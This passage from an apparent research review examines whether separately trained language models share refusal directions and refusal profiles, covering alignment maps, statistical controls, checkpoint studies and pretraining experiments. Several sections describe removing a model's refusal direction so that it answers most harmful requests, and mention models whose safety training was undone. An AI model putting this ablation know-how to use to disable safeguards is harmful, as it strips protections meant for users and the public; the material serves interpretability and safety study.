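$$X_BX_A^\top = \frac{n}{4}\,\mathbf{r}_B\mathbf{r}_A^\top + C$$

where $C$ is how the two models' activations vary together within the groups. If the first term dominates, $R$ will take $\mathbf{r}_A$ close to $\mathbf{r}_B$ however different the two spaces are otherwise. The example shows this. Swapping model B's two harmful activations, so that each goes with the wrong prompt, removes the −4 from the matrix, yet the mapped direction still has a cosine of 1 with $\mathbf{r}_B$. Swapping "Harmful 2" with "Harmless 1" instead brings the cosine down to 0.

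A high cosine after alignment may mean only that both models separate the same two groups of prompts. To rule this out, researchers can fit the rotation on ordinary text without harmful requests. They can also shuffle the pairs within each group and check that the cosine falls. Shuffling across all prompts is a weaker test because it also breaks up the groups.

Template tokens can have a similar effect. Chang and colleagues fitted their rotations to 12,691 paired activations from 512 requests, and about half of these came from chat-template tokens, which are identical in every prompt. In a check on models from one of their three base models, leaving the template tokens out of the fit lowered the cosine similarity between the mapped direction and the target's own direction from 0.92–0.96 to 0.12–0.30. A shared chat template is one of the explanations under test, so an alignment that depends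 on template tokens can't count as evidence for another.

### Measures that need no map

Some quantities are the same in any rotated copy of a model, so researchers can compare them without first aligning the two models. The simplest is the projection of a prompt's activation $\mathbf{x}$ onto the model's own refusal direction $\mathbf{r}$, which a rotation $Q$ doesn't change because $(Q\mathbf{x})\cdot(Q\mathbf{r}) = \mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{r}$. Researchers compute this projection for every prompt in each model and correlate the two lists, which works even if the models have different widths. A high correlation means that the two models order the prompts similarly along their refusal directions, though it doesn't show that the directions themselves correspond.

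The prompts should all be harmful or all harmless, because mixing the two groups produces a correlation from the gap between them. Superficial features of the prompts can also produce a correlation within a group. Chang and colleagues also computed a harm direction at the last token of each request, following the work that separates harmfulness from refusal. In 71 of 75 pretraining runs, the identity of that token explained 97–99% of the variation in projections onto this direction. A likely reason is that 84% of the harmful requests used to find the direction ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. Projections from pairs of these runs with the same corpus correlated at 0.99, but this mostly reflects how the requests end rather than how harmful they are. Comparing only prompts with the same last token lowered the average correlation to 0.74 in the 21 corpora where that token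 dominated the projections in all three runs.

Rotation also preserves the angles between category directions. Researchers compute one direction per category of refusal in each model, take the cosine between every two categories, and correlate these cosines between models. For example, suppose model A's directions for weapons and fraud are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) in two dimensions, and model B's are the same directions rotated by a quarter turn, (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6). The cosine is 0.6 in both models. Joad and colleagues' eleven categories would give 55 cosines per model. Because each category contributes to ten of them, the cosines are not independent, and a significance test should shuffle the category labels rather than the individual values. Shared vocabulary is a concern here too, since some of this arrangement is already visible in OLMo 3 7B before any training.

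Stable rank survives rotation too, because it depends only on singular values. Take a matrix whose rows are $k$ category directions of length 1, and suppose that every two of them have the same cosine $c$. Its squared Frobenius norm is $k$ and its squared largest singular value is $1 + (k-1)c$, so

$$\mathrm{sr} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,c}$$

Eleven perpendicular directions have a stable rank of 11. Eleven directions with cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between them, which are typical of Gemma 2 9B, would have a stable rank between 1.6 and 2.2. Two models can have the same stable rank but unrelated directions, so a match can only support the claim that the models have the same kind of structure.

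Similarity scores for whole spaces are less useful for refusal because they cover everything a model represents. They also differ in which changes to the space they ignore. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that scores based on canonical correlation analysis are unaffected by any invertible linear map, while centred kernel alignment is affected by some of these maps. Scores based on canonical correlation analysis would therefore miss even drastic stretching of the space.

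These scores are also high by chance in wide models. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the chance level of global scores grows with the ratio of dimensions to prompts. The overlap between two models' lists of $k$ nearest neighbours has a chance level of only $k/(n-1)$, or 0.02 for ten neighbours among 501 prompts. The paper's remedy is to shuffle the pairing of prompts $K$ times and compute

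$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles that score at least as high}}{K + 1}$$

Searching over layers inflates the result further. With 16 layers and seven token positions, each of Chang and colleagues' models has 112 candidate directions, so two models have 12,544 possible pairs, and the best of them will look similar even if the models are unrelated. A fair test has to repeat the whole search in each shuffle or fix the layer and position beforehand. Chang and colleagues fixed them. The correlation between projections was 0.401 higher in same-run pairs than in same-corpus pairs at the fixed layer and position, but only 0.101 higher when they used each model's own best layer and position.

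### Testing whether a mapped direction has the same effect

The removal test provides a causal comparison. Researchers map model A's refusal direction into model B, remove it there, and compare the result with removing B's own direction. If $c_0$ is the share of harmful requests that B normally answers, and $c_{\text{map}}$ and $c_{\text{own}}$ are the shares after each removal, the relative effect is

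$$T = \frac{c_{\text{map}} - c_0}{c_{\text{own}} - c_0}$$

$T$ is 0.7 for shares of 30%, 72% and 90%. Chang and colleagues use this measure to compare pretraining runs. Their controls are an unrotated direction and a map fitted to mismatched prompts.

The test is stronger than any cosine because it shows that the mapped direction has an effect in the second model, but it doesn't establish that the two directions are the same. In Chang and colleagues' models, some mapped directions with a cosine of about 0.5 to the nearest of the target's candidate directions had relative effects of 0.90 to 1.20. Others with cosines above 0.9 had effects of only 0.59 to 0.79. A ceiling could explain the strong effects, since removing the target's own direction had already eliminated most refusals, but not the weak ones. Several directions can control refusal within a single model, so a mapped direction may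 work without being the one the target normally uses.

A damaged model can also look like one that has stopped refusing. In one of Bosco and Srinivasan's transfers into Mistral 7B, an automated judge counted 92.5% of the answers as harmful, but only 3.0% were coherent text. They excluded the result, and any version of this test needs the same coherence check.

### Correcting for noise

Two identical models would not correlate perfectly if researchers estimated their refusal rates from a limited number of answers. Spearman's correction estimates what the correlation would be without that noise:

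$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

Here $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, meaning how well each would correlate with a repeat of itself. To estimate reliability, Chang and colleagues split each model's 20 answers per prompt into two halves and computed the correlation $r_{\text{half}}$ between the halves' refusal rates. Measurements from half the data are noisier, so they adjusted this correlation with the Spearman–Brown formula, $\rho = 2r_{\text{half}}/(1 + r_{\text{half}})$.

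With a raw correlation of 0.77 and reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.94, the corrected value is $0.77/\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.94}$, or about 0.815. The correction matters most for very similar models. In Chang and colleagues' first twelve models, same-run pairs had a raw correlation of 0.930 and a corrected correlation of 0.984, so most of the apparent effect of a new post-training seed was noise. As a check, they repeated the post-training of all twelve models with the same seeds, and the corrected correlation between the originals and the repeats was 0.9999.

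The same correction barely changes projections, because their reliability was already 0.993 to 0.999. It matters more for directions estimated from few prompts. If two estimates of the same direction each have a cosine of 0.9 with the true one and their errors are independent, their expected cosine with each other is only about 0.81. Corrections like this don't remove errors that both measurements share, such as those from a judge that mistakes the same kind of refusal for compliance in both models.

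### False matches and the controls they require

Bosco and Srinivasan give the clearest example of a map creating similarity. Besides the rotation, they fitted a ridge-regularised linear map, which can stretch the space as well as rotate it. After passing through this map, random directions had cosines of up to 0.515 with the target's refusal direction, compared with about 0.016 expected by chance in a 4,096-dimensional space. This happens because the map can only output combinations of the target's activations, which vary strongly along the refusal direction when the prompts mix harmful and harmless requests.

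They also tested whether the map depended on correct pairing. Shuffling the pairs lowered the cosine on held-out prompts from 0.95 to 0.17, and with no map it was 0.01. The map had therefore learned a real correspondence, although 0.17 is still about ten times the chance level. In the causal tests, they removed the target's refusal component from each random direction after mapping it. This correction makes the control easier to pass, and it changed the result of the transfer from a Mamba model to Mistral, where the effect had looked non-specific when compared with the uncorrected random direction.

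Their evidence for the rotation is better. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect harmful requests from one model's activations, then used the rotation to apply it to another model. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. The probe scored 1.00 with correct pairs and 0.33 with shuffled ones. In a harder test, they fitted the probe and rotation on seven categories of prompts and evaluated them on the eighth. On the hardest category, discrimination, the mapped probe scored 0.75 and the target model's own probe scored 0.78. Across all categories, the two probes' scores had a correlation of 0.99. This is fairly good evidence that the models share more than a crude split between two sets of prompts, but the seven categories used for fitting still contain that split.

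A high probe score can also come from vocabulary alone. In OLMo 3 7B, probes that separated harmful requests from ordinary instructions had an AUROC of about 0.9 near initialization, before the model could have learned anything about harm, because even random weights give different words different activations. Rewording the test prompts lowered the early scores for some categories to about 0.6–0.8, but the scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum. Probes on the untrained model scored close to chance only when the harmless prompts were copies of harmful ones with the harmful content replaced and the structure kept. Two untrained models could therefore appear to share a direction for harm. Bosco and Srinivasan partly address this by using prompts matched in wording and length. On these prompts, a probe of surface features scored 0.54, while the mapped probe still scored 1.00.

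A comparison of refusal geometry between two separately trained models needs at least the following controls:

- A same-run pair as the upper reference and two untrained models of the same architectures as the lower one.
- Harmful and harmless prompts with matched wording and endings, and a layer and token position fixed in advance.
- A rotation fitted without template tokens, on text that doesn't contain the contrast under test.
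- The same fit with pairs shuffled across all prompts, and again with pairs shuffled only within each group.
- Random directions passed through the same map, in the cosine comparison and in the causal test, with a check that the model's answers remain coherent.
- A reliability estimate for every measured quantity, reported next to the raw and corrected values.

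## What released models and their checkpoints show

Most of the evidence on convergence comes from models that developers had already released. Researchers studying these models cannot change one training factor while holding the rest fixed. The results can still show what a controlled experiment has to explain, and comparing one model's checkpoints helps clarify what a refusal direction is.

### Comparisons between model families

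Refusal directions are distinctive enough to trace a model's ancestry because those of independently trained models are nearly orthogonal. Xu and Sheng compared eight such models of about 7 billion parameters each, including Mistral, Granite, Baichuan 2 and BLOOM. The 28 pairwise cosines lay between −0.018 and 0.031, roughly what random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would give. Even Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, both from Meta, had a cosine of only 0.007. All these values could arise because the models' internal coordinates are unrelated.

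These fingerprints partly survive when a model stops refusing. Other people had undone the safety training of two Llama 3 8B variants, but the variants' vectors still had cosine similarities of 0.47 and 0.50 with their family's fingerprint. Much of the vector therefore seems to reflect the general contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, which a model can represent without refusing the harmful ones.

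Families look more alike on measures that don't depend on coordinates. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Skin-Deep*, ran Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on the same 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless instructions, matched by number of tokens. They computed centred kernel alignment between each pair of models, using the layer where each model separated the two groups best. Every pair scored higher than it did in any shuffle of the prompts, although the best layers were at different depths. However, shuffling all 1,000 prompts also mixes the harmful and harmless ones, so this may only mean that all four models can tell the two groups apart.

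The same group removed single directions from six models and counted refusals. In four models, removing at least one direction clearly reduced refusal, but the kind of direction varied. The usual refusal direction worked for Qwen 2.5 7B and SOLAR 10.7B, while for Llama 3.1 8B the clearest effect came from the direction along which activations varied most. The method may explain part of this. Lee and colleagues removed each direction at one layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed it at every layer, which stops later layers from adding it back.

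*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also finds both similarities and differences between models. One direction summarised refusals of harmful requests about equally well in three models (73.5–79.7%). Mistaken refusals of harmless requests were less uniform. The cosine between the directions for the two kinds of refusal was 0.90 in Gemma 3 but 0.67 in a Llama model.

The closest agreement between families is in how models rank harmful requests along a direction computed from 15 pairs of refusing and complying phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course". This agreement may have little to do with harm. Nine models from five architecture families, ranging from DistilGPT-2 (82 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 8B, rank 100 harmful requests almost identically. Each model's ranking agrees with the consensus of the other eight, with a mean AUROC of 0.963. Base models that hardly ever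 refuse produce nearly the same ranking as chat models.

Pretraining alone may not give every model the same scale of harm. The models may instead agree because they all represent the difference between a typical instruction and other text. A test with 20 sets of four sentences points to this simpler explanation. Each set crossed harmful or neutral content with the form of a command or a statement, so a request for a bomb-making tutorial had counterparts about candles and counterparts that only described the object. Sentence form had a partial η² of 0.638, compared with 0.083 for content. (Partial η² is the share of variation that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside.) The test doesn't show that the usual refusal direction has the same problem, since researchers compute that direction from requests rather than stock phrases.

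Refusal directions have also reportedly transferred between quite different architectures, but these transfers depend on a fitted map, so they need the controls that any such map requires.

### Languages within one model

Comparing languages is cleaner in one respect, because the weights and chat template stay the same and only the language of the request changes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. They extracted a refusal direction in one language and removed it while the model processed requests in the others. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well as the English one. With any of these three directions removed, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each answered around 90% or more of harmful requests across the languages in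 which the model normally refused.

Directions from different languages were also roughly parallel. Since refusals begin with different words in different languages, the shared direction can't simply encode the English token "I". It seems to represent something earlier in the computation, which the model then expresses in the words of each language.

Yoruba was the exception. Before any intervention, the three models answered between 57% and 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba. It was also the only clearly low-resource language (one with little text available for training) in the set.

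Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The unaltered model answered 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Those last two rates leave little room for an increase, so Ivanova measured how much of the remaining room each removal used up:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

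Here $c$ is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. The English and Belarusian directions had values between 0.56 and 1.00 in most languages, although the value for the Belarusian direction was only 0.13 in Bashkir. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had no reliable effect, even in their own languages. Removing the Bashkir direction lowered the share of Bashkir requests answered from 88% to about 72%. The model rarely refuses in Bashkir, so the difference between harmful and harmless requests there contains little of whatever produces refusal.

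Researchers disagree about why refusal fails in such languages. Wang and colleagues argue that models separate harmful from harmless requests poorly outside English. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, argue that models usually do represent whether a request is harmful, but that this doesn't lead them to refuse. They tested the same three models in 23 languages. The models refused an average of 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Yet a direction computed from ten high-resource languages separated harmful from harmless prompts in the other languages, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most.

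Harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower projections onto the refusal direction, and adding more of that direction restored many refusals. Some prompts still got an answer, so low projections can't be the only cause of the missing refusals.

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Ivanova found that harmful and harmless prompts formed much less distinct clusters in Bashkir than in English, with silhouette scores of 0.046 and 0.356 (higher means better separated). Aziz and colleagues measured separation along one direction, and two groups can be distinct along one direction even if they overlap in the whole space.

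None of this shows that separately trained models would converge, because a single network learns all these languages together and would be expected to reuse features between them. The Yoruba and Bashkir results do show that a model can carry information about harm without refusing, and the same issue arises in base models.

### The refusal direction in base models

In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues examined whether post-training creates the refusal direction or uses one already present in the base model. They took the direction from four chat models and compared it with the corresponding base models' activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Cosine similarity with the direction was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. They concluded that the base model already has this representation and that post-training repurposes it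 for refusal.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They extracted a separate refusal direction from each of three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, a version with only supervised fine-tuning, and Meta's finished Instruct model. The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with the other two. They then tested whether each direction causes refusal. The first number in the table is the percentage of harmful requests refused after removing the direction, and the second is the percentage of harmless requests refused after adding it.

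| Direction taken from | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 21 / 1 | 99 / 1 | 98 / 0 |
| Base model | 17 / 59 | 99 / 85 | 95 / 8 |
| Fine-tuned model | – | 79 / 100 | 36 / 98 |
| Instruct model | – | – | 1 / 100 |

Du and colleagues conclude that the base model's direction transfers poorly to later versions. This is right for the Instruct model, but adding the direction to the fine-tuned model made it refuse 85% of harmless requests. Removing the direction from that model had no effect. The direction can evidently trigger refusal in the fine-tuned model but isn't necessary for it.

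Unlike the refusal direction, a direction for truthfulness stayed very similar from the base model to the later ones. On the Instruct model, a probe trained on the base model performed within about 4 percentage points of the Instruct model's own probe. So post-training can't have rotated the whole activation space by much, and something else must explain the change in the refusal direction.

The Allen Institute for AI made the fine-tuned model in the table by training Meta's base model on Tülu 3 data, so it isn't an earlier stage of Meta's Instruct model. The last column therefore compares the post-training of two developers. The two models' directions are partly interchangeable, since removing the fine-tuned model's direction from the Instruct model cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 36%. This could be because the models share a base model or because their safety data is similar,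 and we can't tell which from this comparison.

### Two OLMo models through training

Maruyama and Pace followed harmfulness directions through 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from random weights to the finished Instruct model. They contrasted ordinary instructions with harmful prompts from seven BeaverTails categories, using up to 1,000 training prompts per category. They took every direction from layer 15, where a probe on the Instruct model worked best.

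The checkpoints fell into three blocks, each with similar directions. The first covered early and middle pretraining, the second late pretraining and the base model, and the third everything after fine-tuning began. The boundary within pretraining fell among evenly spaced checkpoints, so it probably isn't an artifact of uneven spacing. The largest single shift came between the base model and supervised fine-tuning, and later stages mostly kept the new direction.

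The shift happened in all seven categories at once. The average activation for harmless prompts moved at the same times as the averages for harmful ones. It looks more like the whole representation changed than like the model learned one kind of harm after another. The categories did not change in exactly the same way, since privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to the general harm direction during fine-tuning.

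Maruyama and Pace also added directions from six checkpoints to the finished Instruct model, which refused about 31% of a balanced mixture of harmful and harmless questions. The earliest directions mostly made its answers incoherent. Directions from about 100,000 pretraining steps onwards had modest, predictable effects, while even small amounts of the post-training directions could greatly increase refusal.

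The early directions may still have been useful in their own models, because the tests all used the Instruct model, whose activation space differs from that of the early checkpoints. Subtracting a direction reduced refusals only modestly, which fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. Word overlap between prompts inflates early probe scores and probably affects the earliest directions too.

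Labunets avoids part of this problem by testing each checkpoint with its own direction. He used 60 harmful prompts to compare five releases of OLMo 2 1B: the base model, the supervised fine-tuning and preference training checkpoints, and two reinforcement-learning checkpoints. The base model refused few of the prompts, and removing its direction had almost no effect. The four later models refused nearly all of them, and removing the direction reduced refusal in each. The effect was much smaller after supervised fine-tuning alone than after the later stages, even though the directions from all four models were closely aligned.

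The null result for the base model is limited evidence because the model rarely refuses, so removing the direction has few refusals to prevent. Adding the direction is more informative in such a model. In the Llama 3.1 8B base model, it raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 1% to 59%. A base model can therefore have a direction that produces refusals when added, even if the model rarely refuses otherwise.

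Removing the refusal direction also had a smaller effect after fine-tuning in the Llama comparison, where the fine-tuned model still refused 79% of harmful requests with its own direction removed. This might suggest that preference training or reinforcement learning concentrates refusal in one direction. But both fine-tuned models come from the Allen Institute for AI, so the institute's fine-tuning data could equally be responsible. The Qwen and Yi models in the original 13-model study also learned to refuse through fine-tuning, yet removing a single direction worked well on them.

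### Reading a direction and controlling behavior with it

The results for base models seem to conflict because some experiments test whether researchers can read harmfulness from a direction in the model's activations, while others test whether changing the activations along that direction changes what the model does.

Suppose $\mathbf{d}$ is the difference between a base model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Let $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ be the chat model's refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. Along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, the averages of the two groups differ by

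$$\hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \mathbf{d} = \|\mathbf{d}\|\cos\theta$$

Along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, the group means are $\|\mathbf{d}\|\cos\theta / s$ standard deviations apart, where $s$ is the spread within each group. This separation can be large even when $\cos\theta$ is small. For example, take $\|\mathbf{d}\| = 20$, $s = 1$ and a cosine of 0.155, the value for OLMo 3 7B and its base model. The means are then 3.1 standard deviations apart, and if the projections are normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the means would sort about 94% of prompts correctly. So the chat model's direction can separate the groups in a base model even when the base model's own direction is nearly perpendicular to it.

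Control depends on the layers that come afterwards. Let $m(\mathbf{x})$ be the model's preference for starting its answer with a refusal, as a function of the activation $\mathbf{x}$. Adding a small amount $\alpha$ of the direction changes this preference by approximately

$$\Delta m \approx \alpha\,\hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \nabla m(\mathbf{x})$$

The difference $\mathbf{d}$ doesn't appear in this expression. Post-training can change $\nabla m$ by altering the later layers, even if harmful and harmless prompts produce the same activations as before. A direction that had only carried information about harm would then start to control refusal.

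The main findings are compatible. Arditi and colleagues showed that harmfulness can be read along the chat model's direction before post-training. Du and colleagues, and also Labunets, showed that post-training greatly changes which directions control refusal. Pretraining data and safety data could therefore both be causes of convergence.

### Why these comparisons cannot identify a cause

Released models differ in too many ways at once to show what makes their refusals similar. The Qwen and Yi chat models are a good example, because Arditi and colleagues list the same chat template for both. If their refusals turned out to be especially alike, the template could explain it, but so could other similarities. Both families learned to refuse through fine-tuning, and both developers are Chinese companies that may have used similar pretraining text or the same teacher models. Even with the same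 template, the best refusal direction came from the last template token in all four Qwen models and Yi 34B, but from the fifth-last token in Yi 6B.

Differences between models are just as hard to interpret. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 complied with about 70% of a set of clearly harmful requests, while other chat models behaved quite differently. The causes could not be separated because the developers don't disclose their safety data or training pipelines, so the paper's main analysis uses base models trained for the study.

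Adding more released models would give limited help. Eight models give 28 pairs, but each model appears in seven of them, so one developer's unusual choices affect a quarter of the comparisons. A model's documentation may also omit which teacher models supplied its training answers. Statistical adjustment can't remove the influence of an unrecorded factor or separate two factors that always change together.

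Open projects such as OLMo disclose how their models were trained, but their checkpoints come from training stages run in a fixed order. Supervised fine-tuning changes the data, the training objective and the conversation format together, and each later stage starts from the previous stage's weights. Each of these checkpoint studies also follows a single pretraining run, so it can't show how much the refusal direction would have differed with another seed.

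## Experiments that repeat or alter pretraining

To measure how much a model's refusals depend on the particular pretraining run, researchers need several runs on the same data, and each run takes a lot of computing time. One run of a 1-billion-parameter model took Chang and colleagues about four days on eight GPUs. They did four such runs themselves and took 75 more from DataDecide, a collection of models that Magnusson and colleagues published in 2025 to compare pretraining datasets.

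### 150 models from 75 pretraining runs

DataDecide covers 25 corpora. At the 1-billion-parameter size, it has three runs per corpus, each on 100 billion tokens. The runs differ only in their seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The corpora come from five families of mostly web text (C4, DCLM, Dolma, Falcon and FineWeb). Many are variants of one another, such as Dolma without Reddit or DCLM with a stricter quality filter, so two corpora can share many documents.

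Chang and colleagues gave every base model the same post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 chat models. They followed the Tülu 3 recipe, using supervised fine-tuning that included the recipe's safety data and then preference training. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. WildGuard, an automatic judge, labelled each answer as a refusal or not. The researchers then correlated the models' refusal profiles, correcting for noise.

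The mean correlation was 0.984 for same-run pairs, 0.811 for same-corpus pairs and 0.779 for cross-corpus pairs. This order held in all 25 corpora. A new run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and a new corpus lowered it by only another 0.032, although the group had predicted that the corpus would matter at least as much as the run. Results were similar for smaller models. On DCLM-Baseline, the corpus the group studied most closely, same-corpus pairs correlated at 0.784 with 150 million parameters and at 0.770 with 300 million, while same-run pairs stayed above 0.98.

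A profile is distinctive enough to identify the run it came from. The group took one post-trained model from each run and looked for the most similar profile among the models with the other post-training seed. The match came from the same run in all 75 cases, and in 98% of cases with only 50 random prompts. Identifying the corpus was much harder when the reference profiles didn't include the model's run. It worked for 24 of 50 models, compared with two expected by chance, so the corpus leaves some trace in the profile.

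One corpus, made up of only the 3% of DCLM documents that a classifier for educational text rated highest, had a much larger effect. Models trained on it correlated at 0.794 with each other but at only 0.647 with models trained on the other corpora. The average corpus effect of 0.032 may therefore reflect the similarity of the other 24 corpora as much as the influence that pretraining text can have.

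The judge, WildGuard, makes systematic errors that could have inflated the same-run figure. By its labels, the models answered 52.8% of the jailbreak prompts, but a correction based on human labels lowers this to 27.8%. Same-run models often write nearly identical answers, so the judge may make the same mistake on both. To check this, two authors labelled 1,200 answers from four models without seeing the judge's labels. With the human labels, the raw correlation was 0.635 for same-run pairs and 0.479 for same-corpus pairs. The difference of 0.156 is somewhat smaller than the 0.203 from the judge's labels on the same answers, but still clear.

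### Training again from the same seed

Runs with different seeds might refuse differently because they start from different weights or because they read the data in a different order. Chang and colleagues tested this by repeating one of the DCLM-Baseline runs twice from its original seed. The repeats started from exactly the same weights as the original, but the weights differed slightly after one training step, probably because GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order and rounding makes the order matter. By the end of training, the distance between the repeats and the original was 94% of the distance between runs with different seeds.

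After identical post-training, models from the three same-seed runs had a mean correlation of 0.844. The correlation was 0.814 for models with different seeds on this corpus and 0.985 for pairs from the same run, so sharing a seed closed less than a fifth of the gap. Even this small increase may be specific to these runs, since on harmless prompts the same-seed models were slightly less alike than models with different seeds (0.819 versus 0.851).

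The group also trained one run that shared only its starting weights with an existing run and another that shared only its data order. Pairs that shared starting weights and pairs that shared data order each correlated at 0.822, while pairs that shared neither correlated at 0.823. The comparison used only four base models, and correlations for individual pairs of base models ranged from 0.793 to 0.851, so it could have missed a modest effect.

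Models from the same run therefore seem to refuse alike because they inherit the same trained weights. Reusing a seed doesn't reproduce those weights, at least on ordinary GPU software. Two models trained separately with the same corpus, starting weights, data order and post-training reached a correlation of only about 0.84, which is a useful upper reference for the other correlations. Pairs trained on different corpora are not far below that, at 0.779.

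### How much of the similarity comes from shared safety data

The 150 models share their architecture, size, tokenizer, chat template, preference data and safety data. Cross-corpus models differ only in their pretraining text and the randomness of training, so the 0.779 figure does not show that models converge even when their developers share nothing.

Part of the correlation also comes from the prompts. Almost any two models will refuse the plainest harmful requests and comply with the most effective jailbreaks, which makes their profiles look alike. Chang and colleagues estimated this effect on 1,212 prompts that combine 300 harmful requests with 91 jailbreak wordings. For each model, they subtracted the average effect of each wording and each request, leaving only how the model responded to particular combinations. The cross-corpus correlation on these prompts fell from 0.741 to 0.365,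 and the same-corpus correlation from 0.772 to 0.421, but same-run pairs still correlated at 0.946. Separately trained models are mostly alike in which requests and wordings they tend to refuse, and much less alike in how they respond to particular combinations.

The best test of the role of shared safety data is the group's follow-up on DCLM-Baseline, which used different safety data. The group replaced 110,800 fine-tuning examples with the same number from other public datasets, including two from NVIDIA. They kept the number of refused harmful requests the same and left the other 755,338 fine-tuning examples and the preference training unchanged. They then compared models trained on the old and new safety data.

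| What the two models share | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run and safety data | 0.985 |
| Seed, corpus and safety data | 0.844 |
| Corpus and safety data | 0.814 |
| Safety data (average over all 25 corpora) | 0.779 |
| Pretraining run | 0.558 |
| Corpus | 0.470 |

Every row except the fourth comes from DCLM-Baseline. Changing the safety data lowered the same-corpus correlation from 0.814 to 0.470, a drop roughly ten times the average effect of changing the corpus. Changing the safety data also mattered more than changing the run. Two models built on the same base model but with different safety data were less alike (0.558) than two from separate runs with the same safety data, the opposite of what the group had predicted.

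Most of the agreement between cross-corpus models probably depends on their shared safety data. The experiment doesn't include pairs that differ in both corpus and safety data, which would be the fairest comparison with models from separate developers. The correlation for such pairs would presumably be a little below 0.470, and some of it would come from the preference data, which the group never changed. About 4% of the preference examples reuse prompts from the removed safety data, so the swap was not quite complete.

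The effect depends heavily on the prompts. On prompts from WildJailbreak, whose training examples were part of the old safety data, models from the same pretraining run with different safety data correlated at only 0.390. On the 1,212 prompts from HarmBench, a separate benchmark, they correlated at 0.821. Models from separate runs with the same safety data correlated slightly less (0.773), so on those prompts the pretraining run mattered more than the safety data. This fits the prediction that new safety data changes a model's profile mostly where the data's coverage changes.

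The swap changed several things at once. Tülu 3's safety data also includes refusals of 10,087 harmless requests, while the replacement includes none, and different models wrote many of the answers. The new models were stricter, answering about 25% of the jailbreak prompts by the judge's labels, compared with 49% before. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the profile moved because of the harmful requests, the harmless ones or the models that wrote the refusals.

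The earlier pattern also appeared within the new safety data, where same-run pairs correlated at 0.966 and same-corpus pairs at 0.788. The group also used the new data to post-train models pretrained on two mixtures of DCLM and Dolma. Across the three corpora, changing the corpus lowered the correlation by 0.034, compared with 0.009 under Tülu 3's data. The corpus effect was small under both sets of safety data, but its size differed between them.

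A comparison with a released model suggests that the shared architecture and training budget matter too. The Allen Institute's OLMo 2 1B had almost the same post-training as the 150 models, including the same safety data, but has a somewhat different architecture and was pretrained on about 4 trillion tokens. Its profile's mean correlation with theirs was 0.636, clearly below the cross-corpus figure. For DCLM-Baseline models, the correlation with OLMo 2 1B rose from 0.318 at 150 million parameters to 0.672 at 1 billion, so similar capability may be one reason models refuse the same prompts.

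### Pretraining text from before chat assistants

If models refuse in similar ways because their pretraining text contains refusals by ChatGPT and other assistants, models trained on older text should refuse differently. DataDecide allows a rough test because it includes models trained on C4, a corpus Google built from an April 2019 web crawl, more than three years before ChatGPT's release.

In the results of Chang and colleagues, C4 models are typical. Their mean correlation with models from the other 24 corpora is 0.786, slightly above the average of 0.779 and very close to the 0.796 between separate runs on C4. Their overall rate of answering jailbreak prompts is also typical, at 51.5% by the judge's labels.

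Models can therefore reach similar profiles without seeing a chat assistant's refusals during pretraining. This doesn't rule out distillation, because the C4 models, like all the others, learned from model-written refusals in post-training. The contrast in dates is also weaker than it looks, since much of the text in the other corpora is probably older than ChatGPT too.

The variants of Dolma also test whether particular kinds of text make the models' profiles alike. Models trained on the full Dolma corpus had a mean correlation of 0.792 with models trained on other corpora. The figure was 0.796 without Flan, a large collection of instructions and answers, 0.783 without Reddit, and 0.801 without code. None of these sources seems to explain the similarity.

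These results are evidence against pretraining text being the main reason models refuse the same prompts. They don't test the rival idea that models share a concept of harm, because all of these corpora describe harm at length.

### How often models refuse

The corpus may matter more for how often a model refuses than for which prompts it refuses. Using WildGuard as the judge, Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variation in the models' overall rates of answering jailbreak prompts to the corpus, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. But the 95% interval for the corpus runs from 12% to 70%, and the result depends on the judge. With Qwen3Guard, the corpus explained 23% and the run 49%. On harmless prompts, again with WildGuard, the corpus explained 12% and the run 72%.

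This variation makes studies with one model per condition unreliable. Suppose researchers estimate a corpus's average rate from $n$ pretraining runs, with $m$ post-training seeds for each. Individual runs differ with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, and post-training seeds with one of 2.1 points, so the standard error of the estimate is

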